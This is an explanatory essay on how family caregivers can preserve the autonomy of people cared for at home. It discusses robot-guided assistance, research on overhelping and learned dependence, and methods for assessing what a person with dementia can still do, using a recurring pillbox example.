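# Preserving the autonomy of people cared for at home when technology guides family caregivers

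## Family care, autonomy and the proposal to guide caregivers with robots

Family caregivers are relatives, partners or friends who regularly help an ill, disabled or old person without professional training and usually without pay. Much of that help is with everyday tasks, and the caregiver repeatedly has to judge how much of a task to do. Too little help can leave the person stuck or in danger, while too much can take away tasks and choices the person could still manage. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2020), in *Assistive robots for the social management of health*, proposed that robots could guide caregivers in this judgement instead of replacing them.

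Suppose a woman of 78 with early dementia is filling her weekly pillbox, which has a compartment for each day, while her son sits across the table. She has filled Monday and Tuesday correctly, but now she holds a tablet over the box and does not move. Her son could say "Wednesday next", point to the compartment, or take the bottle and finish the job himself. He could also wait, since she may only be thinking. He does not know which of these she needs, and she has not said which she would like. If he keeps quiet and she puts the tablet in Tuesday's compartment, she may take a double dose. If he takes over every week, she will probably stop filling the pillbox herself.

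### Who gives the care

In the United States, 63 million people, nearly one adult in four, had given ongoing care in the past year to an adult or to a child with a complex medical condition or disability, according to AARP's *New Report Reveals Crisis Point for America’s 63 million Family Caregivers* (2025). AARP, a membership organisation for older Americans, and the National Alliance for Caregiving surveyed 6,858 caregivers from a nationally representative online panel. The total includes about 4 million caregivers who looked after only children and 11.2 million who received some payment, so it is slightly broader than the usual picture of unpaid care for an ageing parent.

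Health workers sort everyday tasks into two groups. Activities of daily living are basic tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. Instrumental activities are the tasks needed to run a household and manage daily life, such as shopping, cooking, and managing money and medication. In the survey, 65% of caregivers helped with at least one basic activity, and almost all helped with an instrumental one. Only 11% had received any training for either.

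Filling the pillbox usually counts as an instrumental activity, but *As Family Caregiving Grows So Does the Need for Reform* (Medicare Rights Center, 2025) lists medication management among the complex medical and nursing tasks, along with injections and wound care. More than half of caregivers take on such tasks, and just over 20% have had formal training in them. The son has most likely had no instruction, however the task is classified.

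In a companion report on the 51 million Americans who care for someone aged 50 or over, AARP found that caregivers spent an average of 26 hours a week providing care and had been doing so for an average of five years. Nearly one in four looked after a person with a memory problem or dementia. That is enough time to form good or bad habits of helping, but the survey cannot show which, because it asked what caregivers do and what preparation they had, not how well their help fits the person.

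### Deciding and doing

A common and useful way to think about that fit comes from the bioethicist Bart Collopy, who argued in 1988 that conflicts over autonomy in long-term care can start with muddled concepts, before anyone has done anything wrong. He described six pairs of contrasting kinds of autonomy. Li's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (2022), applied all six to care robots. The pair that matters most for the pillbox is decisional autonomy, the ability and freedom to make one's own choices without coercion, and executional autonomy, the ability and freedom to carry them out oneself.

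A person can have decisional autonomy without executional autonomy, or the reverse. Suppose the woman has arthritis rather than memory problems. She knows what each tablet is for, and after talking to her doctor she has decided to keep taking the one that makes her drowsy. She cannot open the bottles, so her son fills the box while she tells him what goes where. She has lost executional autonomy over this task but kept decisional autonomy. A writer in Health Care Ethics USA counts frail people in this position among the greatest challenges for health care providers, at home as much as in a hospital. Professionals can turn to a surrogate when someone cannot decide, but they have no such routine for someone who can decide and depends on other people to act.

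Now suppose her hands are steady, and her son has sorted the tablets into seven heaps. She drops each heap into its compartment. She does not know what the tablets are for, and nobody has asked her whether she wants to take them. A visitor would see her filling her own pillbox, but somebody else has made every choice in the task.

Both definitions mention freedom as well as ability, and freedom is easy to overlook in family care. In the original scene, the woman may be able to find Wednesday if she has another ten seconds. If her son reaches across and does it for her, she loses executional autonomy over that step because he intervened, not because of her dementia. This is overhelping, which means giving more help than the person needs or wants for a step of a task.

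The son can handle some of the tablets without reducing his mother's autonomy. Collopy also distinguishes direct autonomy from delegated autonomy, in which a person authorises somebody else to decide or act. If she says "You do it this week, I'm tired", and he does, she has used her autonomy. Collopy distinguishes immediate from long-range autonomy as well. Letting her skip a tablet she dislikes respects her choice tonight, but if she falls ill as a result, she may lose many later choices. Filling the box for her tonight may be harmless, or it may be the start of her forgetting how. These distinctions do not settle what the son should do, but they give him reason not to judge his mother's independence only by whether she moves the tablets herself.

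Li also suggests that the two main kinds of autonomy, deciding and acting, depend on each other, since someone who can never act on a wish may in time lose control over decisions as well. Li gives the example of My Spoon, a feeding device that a person with disabled arms controls with a joystick. The user can choose the next mouthful without asking anyone, and so regains some ability to act and perhaps some control over decisions. The argument is plausible, but Li based it on what the device can do and did not measure whether its users made more of their own decisions.

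### Autonomy through other people

Feminist philosophers have objected for decades to the ideal of a person who needs nobody, and they developed an alternative called relational autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, "relational" can be used in a modest sense, to mean that people can be autonomous without being self-sufficient. It can also be used to make a larger claim, that relationships and social circumstances shape people so thoroughly that no self exists apart from them.

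Philosophers who accept this disagree about how relationships bear on autonomy. On causal accounts, relationships strengthen or weaken a person's capacity to govern her own life, so the question is whether the son's way of helping, over months, leaves his mother better or worse at making up her mind. On constitutive accounts, certain relationships or social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana, for example, requires that people have actual power over the choices that matter to the direction of their lives. A mother whose son can overrule her whenever he likes would not meet this requirement, even in a week when he doesn't overrule her.

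Kropf (2025), in *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, applies the idea to dementia. Friends and close relatives know what a person has liked, believed and refused over a lifetime, and they can speak for those values when the person no longer can. The obvious danger is that "relational" becomes a polite word for letting the family decide. To guard against this, Kropf requires relatives to draw on the person's earlier values rather than their own interests, and to be able to justify what they decide. These conditions help, but a sincere son can still misremember his mother's wishes. A related problem is that a person may simply defer to her family. Philosophers disagree about whether a wife who defers to her husband in everything, and seems content to, is autonomous. A mother who answers every question with "whatever you think, dear" raises much the same question.

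People who live with dementia do not agree on what autonomy means either. In *The meaning of autonomy when living with dementia*, Wolfe, Greenhill and colleagues (2020) asked 11 people with dementia and nine family carers in the United Kingdom to rank statements about autonomy, and grouped those who ranked them similarly. The largest group, eight people of whom five were carers, put independence and self-expression first. A man with vascular dementia and another carer accepted dependence, and even decisions by trusted relatives, as long as others included them. A man who lived alone took the opposite view and wanted to decide everything for himself. One woman with Alzheimer's disease cared more about company and being of use than about having a say in decisions. The other eight fitted no group, and twenty people are too few to show how common any of these views is. But the study gives a caregiver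 good reason not to assume that the person he cares for wants what he would want. The participants also showed some agreement on the importance of being kept active and of having time to think before making a decision, which modestly supports the son's option of waiting.

### The proposal

If autonomy depends partly on how other people behave, then a machine might protect it by changing what the helper does. This is roughly where Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, of the Human-Robot Interaction Lab at Tufts University, come in. They write about socially assistive robots, which help by talking, gesturing and encouraging and not by physical force. Most research on such robots concerns a robot and one user. Their paper is about a robot that takes part in dealings between people, as a mediator, and they give it five possible functions:

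- changing how others perceive the person, for instance by bringing up achievements in front of a doctor
- enhancing the person's own social behaviour, as when a robot conveys emotion for someone whose face Parkinson's disease has stiffened
- supporting the social behaviour of caregivers, professionals and others, for example by signalling that a conversation has turned aggressive
- providing structure for an interaction
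- changing how the person feels in company, for example by making a stressful conversation easier to bear

Guiding assistance is one way a robot can structure an interaction. A robot can provide structure very lightly, by giving people something to gather round and talk about, as the robotic seal Paro does in care homes. It can also moderate a conversation and draw in whoever has said least. At the most demanding level, it can lead people through a fixed series of steps. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz place "assistance-giving protocols" at this level. These are set sequences that specify what a caregiver should do, what to leave to the person, and when to offer more help.

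Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz argue for the proposal in only a few sentences. Many caregivers are relatives rather than professionals, they write, and often struggle to judge how much support they can give without undermining the person's autonomy. They add that robots are far from able to replace human caregivers, and that replacement would probably be undesirable in most situations, so the two should work as a team. The claim that robots cannot replace caregivers may weaken as the machines improve, although Kropf noted in December 2025 that most socially assistive robots still could not dress people or get them out of bed. Whether replacement is desirable does not depend on what robots can do. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz want robots to increase human contact, whereas many critics fear that robots will reduce it. Li describes how KOMPAÏ, a wheeled robot with a walking frame, could reduce it. An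 old person who practises walking with the robot no longer needs a human helper for that, and loses the conversation that came with the help.

The proposal also has practical appeal because robots handle a scripted exchange more easily than free conversation. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz suggest that a robot could explain the task, assign roles, and prompt the caregiver to offer correction, praise or encouragement. They do not write out a protocol for any task at home. For the pillbox, a small robot on the table might begin by saying that the mother fills it and the son checks it. When she pauses, the robot could suggest that he ask her which day comes next before he touches the bottle.

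In 2020, guiding caregivers with robots was a proposal. The paper's one illustration of guided assistance comes from a classroom, where Chandra and colleagues had a robot or a human adult oversee children teaching one another to write. As a child learns letters, the teacher can expect to be needed less each week, but the son cannot count on that. The same part of the paper describes a robotic head, operated by a hidden person, that led couples through counselling exercises. This is closer to family life, but the exercises concerned affection, not practical help. The authors say that research still has to establish the right level of assistance, and they warn that people who rely too heavily on a robot may lose abilities. They do not settle who should control the robot.

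### Where the technology comes in

Home care technology can interact with the person receiving care, a caregiver in the room, or a caregiver elsewhere. Evidence about one arrangement does not apply to the others.

My Spoon helps the person directly, as do the robots for pill sorting and medication schedules that Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz mention briefly. In the kitchen, a talking pillbox might say "Wednesday" to the mother even with the son out of the house. If an experiment showed that such a device helped people finish the task, that would suggest it could support her executional autonomy. It would not show whether a son who received the same advice would follow it or reach for the bottle anyway.

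When technology guides the caregiver, its advice reaches the care recipient through the caregiver. Some caregivers already seek such advice. *AI is reshaping caregiving. Some see companionship, others warning signs* (Spruill, 2026) describes Heather Ruby of Howell, Michigan, who asked ChatGPT how to care for her husband after his cancer diagnosis and whether her anger was healthy. She later began building an app for other caregivers. A chatbot used this way may be useful, but it has only the caregiver's account to go on. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz have in mind an interaction among care recipient, caregiver and robot, which research papers often call "triadic". The care recipient can hear what the robot suggests to the caregiver and can object.

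In the remaining arrangement, the technology sends information to a caregiver who is elsewhere. According to AARP, about a quarter of those who care for someone aged 50 or over live more than 20 minutes away. KOMPAÏ can record a person's activities and vital signs and send them to relatives or professionals, so a single machine may both give direct help with walking and report to the family. Li points out that families sometimes insist on constant monitoring that the old person does not want, and that this is interference even when well meant. The information is also limited. A pillbox sensor could alert a son that Wednesday's lid stayed shut. He would know that his mother had missed her tablets, but not whether she forgot them, decided against them or could not open the lid.

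## Why family caregivers misjudge how much help to give, and what too much help does

A son who sits beside his mother while she fills her pillbox can misjudge how much help she needs, even though he knows far more than a sensor in the lid could tell him. Most of what researchers know about such misjudgements comes from interviews with caregivers and, less often, with the people they look after. Caregivers can usually explain in interviews why they stepped in, but interviews are a poor way to count how often people help too much, because someone who does so without noticing can't report it.

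### Ability that changes by the day and by the step

Carparelli, Oyebode and Riley (2025), in *Family carers and the provision of person-centred dementia care*, interviewed 30 people in the United Kingdom who cared for a spouse or partner with dementia. Each carer chose some everyday tasks that their partner still did with help, and described who did what. One wife said she would hardly know on some days that her husband had any difficulty, while on others "a confusion comes down" and he really needed her. A husband said his wife might need no help from him or might need help dressing, depending on how much stress she was under.

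Another woman's husband made coffee without help first thing every morning, as he had for 50 years, but struggled if she asked him for a cup at any other time. Presumably the morning routine helped him get from one step to the next. If his wife judged his ability from only one time of day, she would overestimate or underestimate the help he needs at another.

Ability also differs between the steps of a single task. For *Designing technology to support greater participation of people living with dementia* (2024), Wilson, Doyle and colleagues spoke in Ireland with five men with early-stage dementia, four of their family caregivers and five health professionals. They use "overhelping" for cases where a caregiver notices an error, worries about it, and takes over the whole activity although the person could still do parts of it. One professional described families who drop off groceries when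 perhaps only the shopping list had become too hard. The person no longer walks to the local shop, and so loses the exercise and the company. Another professional asks families which part of a task they do, and whether the person still does any of it. In the pillbox case, the mother may be able to read labels and open compartments, and lose track only of which day comes next.

Some caregivers become very good at noticing changes. In *Maintaining trust and seeking support*, relatives of older people with mental health problems described constantly adjusting their role as the illness fluctuated. One had learnt as a child to tell, within seconds of coming home from school, whether it was a good day. But caregivers can't tell from a person's mood which tasks, such as managing a button or a tablet, will cause trouble.

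### Why caregivers take over

Fear of mistakes can lead caregivers to help more and the people they care for to rely on that help. A man of 58 with Lewy body dementia told Wilson and colleagues that he had been terrified to go for a drink with his brothers because his wife was not coming. Another man's wife walked to Mass with him because she feared he would not make it there and back. Professionals in the study said that when a caregiver does more to keep the person safe, the person can get less practice and lose confidence, which leaves both of them more afraid. They called the result learned helplessness, a psychologists' term for giving up when one's own efforts seem to make no difference. The evidence for this cycle came mostly from the professionals' accounts. The researchers saw caregivers answer for the men and correct them, but they met only four caregivers and did not follow anyone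 over time, so they could not show that the help caused the passivity.

With medication, the fear is often reasonable. One wife in the British dementia study laid out her husband's tablets and handed them to him because she did not want him to overdose or miss doses, and felt she could not risk a mistake. If he takes a double dose on his own, the harm is immediate and everyone knows she was responsible for watching him. Forgetting how to manage his tablets because she always does it takes months, and nobody can trace the loss to a particular day. A careful caregiver therefore has a good reason to do slightly too much each time, even if she would never have agreed to give that much help overall.

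Caregivers also do tasks themselves because it is quicker. One woman in the same study had taken over the cooking because that was faster and easier than standing over her husband while he did it. She said she stopped encouraging him mainly when she was tired and several things had already gone wrong that day. Another said she had to stop herself from stepping in, because speed was "not always the point". Both women knew their husbands could do more, but they did not always have the time or energy to let them.

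Care recipients can make it harder for caregivers to judge how much help to give by saying nothing. Odom, Henderson and colleagues (2026), in *Roles undertaken by family caregivers to help individuals with cancer manage symptoms*, interviewed 20 caregivers, 20 patients and 25 clinicians at a cancer centre in the southeastern United States. One patient still felt well enough to push themselves and was unlikely to ask for help unless a task was impossible. The patient added that this probably made it hard for a caregiver to know what to do. Other patients worried about burdening their families. One caregiver learnt only at a doctor's appointment that the woman they looked after had been nauseous, although there were two nausea medicines at home. The caregiver then began giving her a nausea pill every morning.

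The caregiver's response is understandable, but it took the patient from too little help to what may have been too much in a single step, and the patient no longer decided whether to take each dose. A daily pill also removed the reason to ask whether the patient felt sick that day, which was what the caregiver had needed to know. Odom and colleagues had excluded patients with documented dementia, so the patient's silence did not come from an inability to explain.

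Caregivers can also find it hard to give tasks back. Rimmer, Balla and colleagues (2024), in *It's a delicate dance*, interviewed 19 relatives of people in the United Kingdom with a lower-grade glioma, a slow-growing, incurable brain tumour. People typically live for five to 15 years after diagnosis, and their symptoms can improve for a time. One wife had grown used to making all the decisions while her husband was at his weakest. When he got stronger and began making his own again, she found it hard to "take a back seat". Many relatives did try to hand back jobs such as housework and walking the dog. Rimmer and colleagues interviewed each person once and did not record the time since diagnosis, so they could not say how long a caregiver typically takes to step back, or how many never do.

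Most of these caregivers had no preparation for deciding how much help to give. Caregivers in the dementia study stressed that they had received little guidance on everyday tasks, which fits the finding that only 11% of American caregivers have any training in them. Training would help a caregiver see which step has gone wrong, but it would help less when the caregiver already knows and is exhausted.

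### Who notices too much help

If caregivers help too much without noticing, the people around them should describe the same care differently. For *Adequacy of care provision in long‐term home nursing arrangements*, Seidlein, Buchholz and colleagues (2020) interviewed ten care recipients, eight family caregivers and ten home-care nurses in north-eastern Germany. The care recipients were about 81 years old on average. The interviews covered care that was excessive, insufficient or badly done.

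All eight relatives denied that excessive care occurred. Among the nurses, one thought that "there can never be too much care", some had not seen excessive care in their own work, and others described it in detail. One nurse remembered washing a man in bed and then watching him get up and walk to the kitchen. The nurse thought he could have washed his own face, since he had two good hands.

That nurse was describing professional care, as the nurses mostly were. They blamed excessive help on colleagues with a "helper syndrome", clients who liked to be indulged, and an insurance system that encouraged everyone to use up whatever services it would pay for. The care recipients thought that their relatives, not the nurses, did too much. Relatives took over tasks because they did not know or understand what the person could still manage. Some care recipients kept this to themselves because they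 were afraid of hurting the relative.

This makes the relatives' unanimous denial less surprising, since some of them may never have heard the complaint. They may also have been right in some cases, because nobody in the study watched the care recipients do the disputed tasks, and people can overestimate what they can do. The samples were small, and in five interviews someone close to the interviewee was in the room, which may have discouraged complaints about family.

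This discomfort may be common even when nobody helps too much. *Exploring the impact of social network change* reports that its participants, older people living at home, felt dependent and stressed when helpers entered their lives, whether the helper was a nurse or a neighbour who had started doing the shopping. They tried to repay the help with petrol money, favours and thanks, so a person who thanks a caregiver may be doing so because they feel indebted. The home-care nurses were not very aware that their help had this effect.

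### What too much help does

Overhelping immediately takes a choice or an action away from someone. To find out whether it also makes people less able later, researchers have to help some people and hold back from helping others.

In 1982, Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer published *Induced disability in nursing home patients*, an experiment with 72 nursing home residents. They randomly assigned the residents to three groups and tested how well each resident could do a simple jigsaw puzzle before and after a series of practice sessions. In one group, a helper worked on the puzzle with the resident. In another, the resident had company but got only spoken encouragement, with very little actual help. The researchers left the third group alone between the two tests.

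The residents who had received only encouragement got better at the puzzle, those who had received help got worse, and those left alone fell in between.

The most informative comparison is between the helped residents and those left alone, who did better despite having no practice sessions. Lack of practice therefore doesn't explain the difference, and the help itself seems to have done some damage. A likely explanation is that a person who watches another adult solve an easy puzzle for her concludes that nobody expects her to manage it. It is less clear why encouragement worked, because the encouraged residents got practice, company and a sign of confidence all at once.

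Random assignment makes this good evidence that help can reduce performance on a puzzle, but it is much weaker evidence about family care at home. Most people have no particular need to finish a jigsaw, whereas they have washed and dressed themselves for decades, and such old habits may survive a lot of interference. Everyday tasks can also hurt or tire a person in ways that a puzzle does not. The helpers in the trial were not family, and the sessions were short. Family members may help for years, which could make the effect much larger, but the person they help knows them and can tell them to stop. The trial also could not show whether a decline at one puzzle would last or spread to other tasks, and it was small, with only 24 residents in each group if they were split evenly.

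Margret Baltes, a psychologist of ageing at the Free University of Berlin, and her colleagues recorded what nursing home residents did while washing, dressing or eating, and how staff responded. Staff tended to give help and attention when a resident behaved dependently, for example by asking for help with a sleeve, but tended not to respond at all when a resident put on the sleeve without help. Baltes called this unwritten routine a dependency-support script.

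Baltes and Wahl (1992), in *The dependency-support script in institutions*, observed 22 older people at home and found that dependent behaviour tended to bring support there, as it did in institutions.

Such a routine could develop around the pillbox without anyone intending it. While the mother fills the Monday and Tuesday compartments, her son looks at his phone. When she stops at Wednesday with a tablet in her hand, he puts the phone down, leans across and talks to her. If this happens every week, she may start to hesitate sooner. His attention acts as a reward, which in psychology means a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent.

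This is easily confused with learned helplessness, in which a person has found that nothing she does has any effect. But in Baltes's account, people learn dependence because it very reliably has an effect. The remedies would also differ. If Baltes is right, the son might achieve more by talking to his mother while she is managing Monday and Tuesday than by holding back help on Wednesday.

This evidence doesn't show that caregivers' help teaches dependence, because help follows difficulty in good care too. If a wife gave her husband exactly the help he needed, an observer would still see him struggle and her assist. To test whether the help teaches dependence, somebody has to change how caregivers respond and see whether the person they care for changes, as Baltes and colleagues later tried to do by training nursing home staff. Observations of 22 people can establish that the pattern occurs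 in private homes, but not how common it is or how much of anyone's dependence it explains.

*Psychosocial determinants of functional independence among older adults*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, found that older people with more social support were more independent in daily life. This counts against the view that help is harmful in general, but it does not contradict Avorn and Langer. Social support includes contact and information as well as hands-on help, and the encouraged residents in their study had support in this broader sense. Independence could also lead to more social support, since people who can still get about may find it easier to keep their friends.

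There is little direct evidence from families. Rimmer and colleagues interviewed people with gliomas and report that excessive or unrequested support limited their independence and made it harder for them to manage their illness. In 2026, Odom and colleagues still considered it an open question whether too much assistance leaves cancer patients physically weaker and worsens their symptoms. It is plausible that years of too much help at home reduce a person's abilities, but the best experiment supporting this idea used a jigsaw puzzle rather than everyday care.

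### Dependence as a sensible choice

Baltes came to think that researchers, herself included, had been too quick to treat dependence as a failure. *The Many Faces of Dependency in Old Age* (Baltes, 1996) draws on twenty years of research to argue that people can use learned dependence to adapt to the losses of ageing. A lonely person may do well to accept help with dressing if it brings twenty minutes of conversation. Someone who gets breathless may let a daughter do the washing-up to save energy for the garden. The book describes the preference for independence above all else as a largely North American view, and compares it with European, Japanese and feminist ideas.

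This reasoning belongs to a wider theory, selective optimisation with compensation, which Baltes and Carstensen (1996) set out in *The Process of Successful Ageing*. It describes how people can go on reaching their goals as their capacities shrink. They select the goals that matter most, compensate by finding other means when the old ones fail, and optimise by putting effort into the capacities they still have. Handing over a task can serve all three purposes. For example, a mother may let her son fill the pillbox so that she has the patience to write to her sister. She has selected the letter as her goal, and her son's help compensates for her difficulty with the tablets. Collopy would call this delegated autonomy.

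Caregivers are sometimes less enthusiastic than care recipients about doing tasks that the recipients could do themselves. *Exploring the Influence of Contextual Factors and the Caregiving Process* included interviews with 12 caregivers of people with heart failure. Some felt that the patient could do certain tasks but "allowed" the caregiver, as a spouse or child, to do them. One said that a relative deferred to the caregiver even over things he enjoyed doing with other people, such as going to the hardware store. The German nurses who called some clients "lazy" may have been seeing the same behaviour. None of these accounts includes the care recipient's reasons, so it is hard to say whether a particular person was saving his strength, enjoying the company or finding the task harder than it looked.

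Baltes's argument and her earlier observations are compatible, but together they leave the caregiver with a problem, because someone who has chosen to depend on others can behave exactly like someone whom others have taught to depend on them. It is useful to ask whether the person has another way to get what the dependence brings. If the son visits on Sundays, eats with his mother and talks to her whether or not she needs anything, then her decision to hand him the pillbox is probably a real preference. If he sits down with her only when she fumbles, she has few other ways to get his company.

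### What too little help costs

Advice to do less can also go wrong. The German nurses described a woman who refused help in the evening, although there was money for it. She was exercising her decisional autonomy, and perhaps defending the last part of her life that she still controlled, but she could not take off her own shoes and so went to bed with them on.

People who get too little help can lose abilities as well as comfort. The care recipients whom Seidlein and colleagues interviewed said they received too little physiotherapy and occupational therapy to maintain their abilities. They missed conversation and company even more, since visiting nurses often had time only for physical care. Several could not get out because they lacked equipment or transport. Having somebody to push a wheelchair would have let these people do more and decide more for themselves.

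Families often find out late that they have been doing too little. One woman in the glioma study had to fight for her husband's critical illness insurance because he had stopped opening his post and paying bills, and nobody had recognised these as symptoms of the tumour in time. The cancer patient who had not mentioned nausea at home went without medicine that was in the house.

Holding back help can also be unkind. One wife in the British dementia study described trying to balance letting her husband work something out with "not just letting him struggle and get upset". Carparelli and colleagues think that some of these dilemmas have no correct solution, and that seems right. A rule such as "always give the least help" would ignore the distress that struggling can cause him.

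### Partners who hold back untaught

Many of the 30 partners whom Carparelli and colleagues interviewed tried to give as little help as possible, and only a few had taken over most everyday tasks from someone who could still take part, so it would be wrong to conclude that family caregivers generally take over. Only two said they were deliberately applying the principles of person-centred care, the approach that professionals learn. The others had mostly worked out their methods at home.

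Some of the methods are subtle. One wife left her husband's tablets where he was bound to see them instead of telling him to take them. Another asked her husband whether he thought a clean shirt might be a good idea, because a question left him in control. Several partners gave spoken guidance before helping with their hands. One woman let her husband do the online banking and checked the account every day on her own tablet computer. Another let her husband walk the dog alone in a safe area where everyone knew him, with one tracker on him and another on the dog. She also accepted the tea he made, even when it had gone cold or had a spoonful of coffee in it.

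One wife had taught herself to wait because her husband lost his temper if she stepped in too soon. The relatives of people with glioma reported similar habits. One husband finished his wife's sentences only when she asked him to, and told her when he was about to put the laundry in so that she could do it herself if she wanted to that day.

These examples weaken any argument for guidance that assumes caregivers know nothing about giving the right amount of help. The woman with the trackers would not need a robot to tell her to encourage independence. But the examples should be treated with caution, because the partners had volunteered for dementia research through a national register, nearly all were White British, and people tend to describe their own caring generously. The same interviews also included accounts of hidden car keys, lost tempers and a wife who decided what the couple would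 do after her husband had said no. Often the same person did well at one task and badly at another, so counting "good" and "bad" caregivers in the sample would not be very informative.

### When overriding a relative's wishes is part of good care

Most of these studies assume that a good caregiver protects the other person's autonomy, but Brear, Manderson and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualisations of “good care” within informal caregiving networks for older people*, did not start there. They studied 21 caregivers, 18 of them women, in villages in north-east South Africa where the apartheid government had forced Black people to live. Two of the researchers visited each household 11 times on average, mostly to sit and talk. The caregivers thought that good care meant having the right motives, keeping up hope and always being present, and that it could also mean overruling the older person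 for her own good.

One woman padlocked the gate because her sister, who showed signs of moderate to severe dementia, had wandered off. One morning the sister took the keys, got out and fell before she reached their brother's house. Several caregivers used threats or lies to get people to eat or wash. A daughter refused to take her mother home from a hospital where the nurses had kept the mother waiting for hours and, the mother felt, treated her disrespectfully. The doctor then prescribed medicine that reduced the painful swelling in the mother's feet, and she was glad of it afterwards. Some families controlled an older relative's pension money to stop it being spent on alcohol.

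Brear and colleagues argue that these were rational responses to poverty by people who knew their relatives well. Taps in the area rarely ran more than once a week. A man with kidney failure needed a stick and someone's arm to reach a latrine 25 metres from his back door, down three steps and across uneven ground. With an indoor toilet, he might have gone alone, no matter how his family chose to help him. An outsider who told his wife to encourage more independence would have overlooked how much the route to the latrine limited it.

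This argument is strong for the hospital and the gate, where both available options were bad, but less convincing for the money. The researchers set out to study dementia, but only two of the 21 care recipients had cognitive impairment, so most of the people whom relatives overruled could presumably make their own decisions. No caregiver was known to have legal authority over an older person's finances. One woman, whose son would not buy her wine with her grant, complained that he was stealing it. She later gave up drinking and stopped complaining. The researchers and her paid caregiver attributed the change to the good care she was receiving, but the change does not show that she was wrong to object.

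The study also describes how offering food that a person likes can make coercion unnecessary. A dying woman in her eighties kept refusing the plain maize porridge and greens that her family cooked, and her caregivers sometimes pretended to telephone the hospital or the police to make her eat. Her older sister saved ginger biscuits for her and picked mangoes from her own trees, knowing that she would take those willingly. The sister used threats only when she had nothing in the house that the woman liked.

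## Finding out what the person can do and wants to do

A robot can guide a caregiver well only if whoever sets it up knows which parts of each task the person being cared for can do, which parts they want to keep doing, and what happens if they get one wrong. An occupational therapist, who helps people manage everyday tasks, is the obvious person to find this out. A family caregiver could also learn much of this if they can bear to watch without helping.

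### Splitting the task into steps

Task analysis means splitting an activity into steps small enough to watch one at a time. The observer asks the person to do the whole task in its usual place with her own things, and intervenes only if she is stuck or about to get hurt. For each step, the observer records whether the person did it alone, with verbal help or with physical help. Verbal help includes everything from a hint to a full instruction, which a scale with more levels would separate.

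Filling a pillbox is a good task to watch because nobody swallows anything until later. The observer can let a mistake stand, see whether she notices it, and correct the box afterwards. For the mother, the record of one morning might look like this:

| Step | How she did it | What the observer saw |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the box and bottles | Alone | Went straight to the right cupboard |
| Read the dose on the label | Alone | Read it aloud correctly |
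| Open the bottle | With hands | Could not press and turn the cap |
| Find the next empty compartment | With words | Stopped at Wednesday, went on after "Which day comes next?" |
| Put in the tablets | Alone | Right number each time |
| Compare the full box with the medication list | With words | Did not start until asked |

She needs a medication bottle that is easier to open and two short reminders. Prompting would not help her with the cap, because her trouble opening it has nothing to do with her memory. Summarizing this morning as "She needs help with her medication" would be true but fairly useless, because it leaves out what kind of help she needs.

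In *Direct and indirect assessment of functional abilities in patients with Parkinson's disease*, Oliveira, Bressan and colleagues (2020) scored other tasks in much the same way. They split taking and passing on a telephone message into six parts, including saying who had called and dialling the number, and scored whether the patient managed each part alone, with some help, or not even with help. They also put several medicines on a table and asked patients to pick out their own and explain when they took them. A person could pass that test and still lose her place while filling a weekly pill box, so an observer has to watch her fill the box to find out whether she can.

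### Three accounts of the same ability

Watching someone do everyday tasks takes time, so clinicians usually ask a relative what the person can do. In *Contributions of caregiver management styles to the discrepancy*, Camino, Khondoker and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods with 64 people with dementia in the east of England. They interviewed family caregivers about everyday tasks. Within six months of the interview, an occupational therapist watched each person do two such tasks at home, without the caregiver present. About 72% of caregivers had described worse performance than the therapist saw, 17% had described better performance, and 11% had matched the therapist's observations. The delay is unlikely to explain why most caregivers described worse performance, since dementia would tend to make people do worse by the time the therapist came.

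Some of those caregivers may still have answered accurately, because the interview asked what the person does at home, while the therapist tested what the person could do when asked. A woman who cooks every meal would be correct to report that her husband does not cook, even if he could. The tasks also differed in difficulty. For example, someone who makes a sandwich in front of a therapist may still be unable to cook dinner.

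Bressan, Vale and Speciali (2007), in *The daily life of patients with dementia*, avoided part of this problem by using the same ten questions for both methods. At a hospital in Ribeirão Preto, Brazil, one examiner interviewed the relatives of 25 people with dementia while another watched the patients make coffee, prepare a salad and shop in a mock-up. The relatives' answers averaged 24.8 on a 30-point scale and the observed scores averaged 16.0, with higher scores meaning more disability. Relatives and examiner agreed no more often than chance about the patients' ability to remember appointments and medication.

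Bressan and colleagues suspected that most caregivers "do for the patient" instead of doing things with them. That would make the error hard to correct at home, because a son who always fills the box never sees whether his mother can do it herself. In the English study, caregivers who managed problems by anticipating and prompting tended to underestimate the person, while those who relied on praise and encouragement tended to overestimate them. These habits, together with criticism, depression and anxiety, accounted for only 18% of the variation. The survey was done at one point in time, so it cannot show whether the habit or the misjudgement came first.

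Martyr and Clare (2017), in *Awareness of functional ability in people with early-stage dementia*, asked 37 people to rate themselves before and after each part of a practical test. Their ratings were closer on average to their actual scores than their relatives' ratings were, contrary to the common assumption that someone with dementia is the least reliable judge of her own abilities. The relatives tended to underestimate them. Both sets of ratings correlated with observed ability but not with each other, so each probably contained information that the other lacked. The participants also had the advantage of having just tried the task, unlike someone filling in a questionnaire in a waiting room. A therapist can give the woman with the pillbox the same advantage by asking "How did that go?" while the box is still open.

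The disagreement seems to widen with time. *Trajectories of cognitive and perceived functional decline in people with dementia* (Martyr, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) followed a British cohort that began with 1,537 people with mild-to-moderate dementia. Caregivers reported more difficulty than the people themselves did, and the gap grew from 8.3 to 10.7 points on a 33-point scale over two years. People's ratings of themselves fell at about the same rate as their scores on tests of thinking and memory, while caregivers' ratings fell faster. Caregivers may gradually take over tasks that the person could still do, or they may become better at noticing real difficulties. The researchers did not watch people do the tasks, so the study cannot show which explanation is right.

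In Parkinson's disease, patients and relatives can instead understate disability. Oliveira and colleagues asked 32 patients with suspected mild dementia about the same ten abilities as in Bressan and colleagues' study. A relative was present for 20 of them. Reported disability averaged 1.9 out of 30, but an occupational therapist who watched the patients scored it at 8.0. Both patients and relatives were too optimistic, since the interviewer had recorded the worse answer whenever they differed. The gap was largest for reading and getting about outside, and small for making coffee.

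The reason the direction changed is unclear. The two Brazilian studies came from the same hospital, so neither the questions nor the country explains it. The relatives in Martyr and Clare's study were already too pessimistic in early dementia, which is evidence against the idea that families overlook early losses and become pessimistic only after they have started helping.

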